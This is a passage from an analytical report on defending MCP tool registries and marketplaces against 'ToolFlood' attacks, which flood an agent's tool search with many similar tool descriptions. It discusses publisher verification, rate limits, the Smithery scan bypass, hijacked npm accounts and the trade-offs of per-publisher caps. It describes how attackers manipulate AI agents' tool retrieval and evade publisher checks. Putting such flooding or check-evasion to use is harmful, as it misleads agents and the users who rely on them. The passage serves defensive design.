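The MCP Registry, still a preview in November 2026, ties each server's name to the GitHub account or domain that published it. This prevents a stranger from publishing under a company's name and makes it possible to count servers by account or domain when applying a per-publisher cap. But the name doesn't show whether two GitHub accounts belong to different people. For servers reached over the internet, the registry checks that the publisher controls the name, but doesn't check who controls the server's address.

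*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume minimal to no moderation. It classes mass-created servers as spam, such as one server submitted repeatedly under different names, but says the registry won't remove servers for doing the same thing as others. It may be unclear which of these rules applies to a ToolFlood attack, since its tools have different names and descriptions but similar purposes. The policy also covers servers that don't work, so it would apply to tools like those in the experiments if someone noticed and reported them.

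Removing a server also takes time. The registry marks it as deleted but normally keeps its description available, and each marketplace that copied the entry has to drop it from its own index. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* says applications should get their tools from these marketplaces instead of directly from the registry, so the marketplaces are the natural place for caps and reputation scores.

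As of July 2026, stricter limits on how fast an account can publish were only under consideration. In September 2025, the GitHub user nagarwal-godaddy proposed a default of ten publications per day. At that rate, one account would need 15 days to publish 145 separate servers. But a single MCP server can offer many tools, so a limit on servers might not slow a flood. An operator would have to limit the number of searchable tools instead.

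Smithery scans a server to read its list of tools, but a publisher can bypass the scan by supplying a file that lists them. This is useful for legitimate servers that require a login, but it also allows a tool's description to enter the catalogue without an automatic check that the tool exists.

Jawad and Brunel count the GPT Store among the open catalogues, but that description is now out of date. When the store launched in 2024, OpenAI asked builders to verify their name or a website (*Introducing the GPT Store*). In November 2026, OpenAI stated in *Sharing and publishing GPTs* that personal accounts could no longer create or publish new GPTs and that it was retiring custom GPTs in favour of plugins. Plugin developers must verify their identity before submitting anything, so an attacker would need several verified identities to get around a cap.

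### How vetted publishers can still become a threat

Checking a publisher's identity makes extra accounts more expensive and gives the operator someone to hold responsible. Jawad and Brunel note that these checks don't affect where a tool's description falls in the embedding space. A verified company can write tools that crowd out its competitors' tools just as an anonymous attacker can. Review could catch this, but only if the reviewer looks at the publisher's tools together, since each one may look normal by itself.

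Attackers can also take over accounts that have already passed the checks. Jawad and Brunel describe two cases from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used stolen login credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real names. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the automated release system of TanStack, a software project, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The releases came through the project's approved channel, so they carried valid proof of origin.

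A cap that counted the TanStack project as one publisher would limit its hijacked account to two places on each list, however many packages the attackers controlled. But a worm that steals credentials from one maintainer after another could supply the three or more publishers needed to fill a list. Reputation scores would not help at first in either case, because a stolen account keeps the reputation its owner earned.

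Registries can also have flaws. According to *MCP Registry*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, versions of the registry before 1.7.9 could skip an ownership check when another service was overloaded. A publisher could then link a registry entry to a software package that someone else controlled. OSV rates the severity as low, and the flaw didn't let anyone publish under another person's name.

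The measured evidence for flooding tool retrievers comes from test catalogues. The npm incidents and the market in fake accounts show that attackers can obtain the identities such a flood would need, but neither npm incident was a retrieval flood. The attackers replaced software that people already used, and nothing indicates that they were trying to push other packages out of search results. The MCP Registry's rule against mass-created servers also does not establish that anyone has flooded it.

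### The burden on honest publishers

A per-publisher cap can hide useful tools even when nobody is attacking. Suppose an agent has to find a channel in a company's chat service, read the recent messages, look up a colleague and post a reply. The tools for all four steps may come from the service's publisher, so a cap of two would leave half of them off the list. The agent could search again for each step, but this takes extra time and only works if the agent notices that a tool is missing.

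The problem is worse when an agent searches only the tools its user has connected. If these come from two publishers, a search with a cap of two tools per publisher can return at most four, even if the list has room for five. Caps therefore work better in a public marketplace, where many publishers offer competing tools, than in a private set of connected services, where the user has already decided whom to trust.

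Jawad and Brunel don't report how the cap or the reputation rule affects ordinary searches, or how they assigned honest tools to publishers. If they gave each honest tool its own publisher, the cap would have done no harm in their test. An operator would need to measure that harm on real traffic. Exempting large, well-known publishers would reduce it, but would also make their accounts more valuable to steal.

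Reputation scores put newcomers at a disadvantage. If a new honest publisher started at 0.3, the score given to the attacker in the test, its tool would need a similarity 0.30 higher than an established rival's. Few new tools could manage that, and a tool that never appears on a list can't earn a better reputation through use. A higher starting score would help honest newcomers, but it would help the attacker's new accounts just as much.

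One compromise would be to cap all new publishers as a group. If a list of five reserved one place for them, an attacker's new accounts could hold only that place, however many there were, and by the counting rule they could push out only the tool at clean rank 5. Honest newcomers would have to compete with the flood for that place, so a large attack could still keep them off the list. An operator could vary which new tool gets the place and promote those that work well, but an attacker with 100 tools would still get it most of the time against a handful of honest newcomers. No published test has measured how well this would work.
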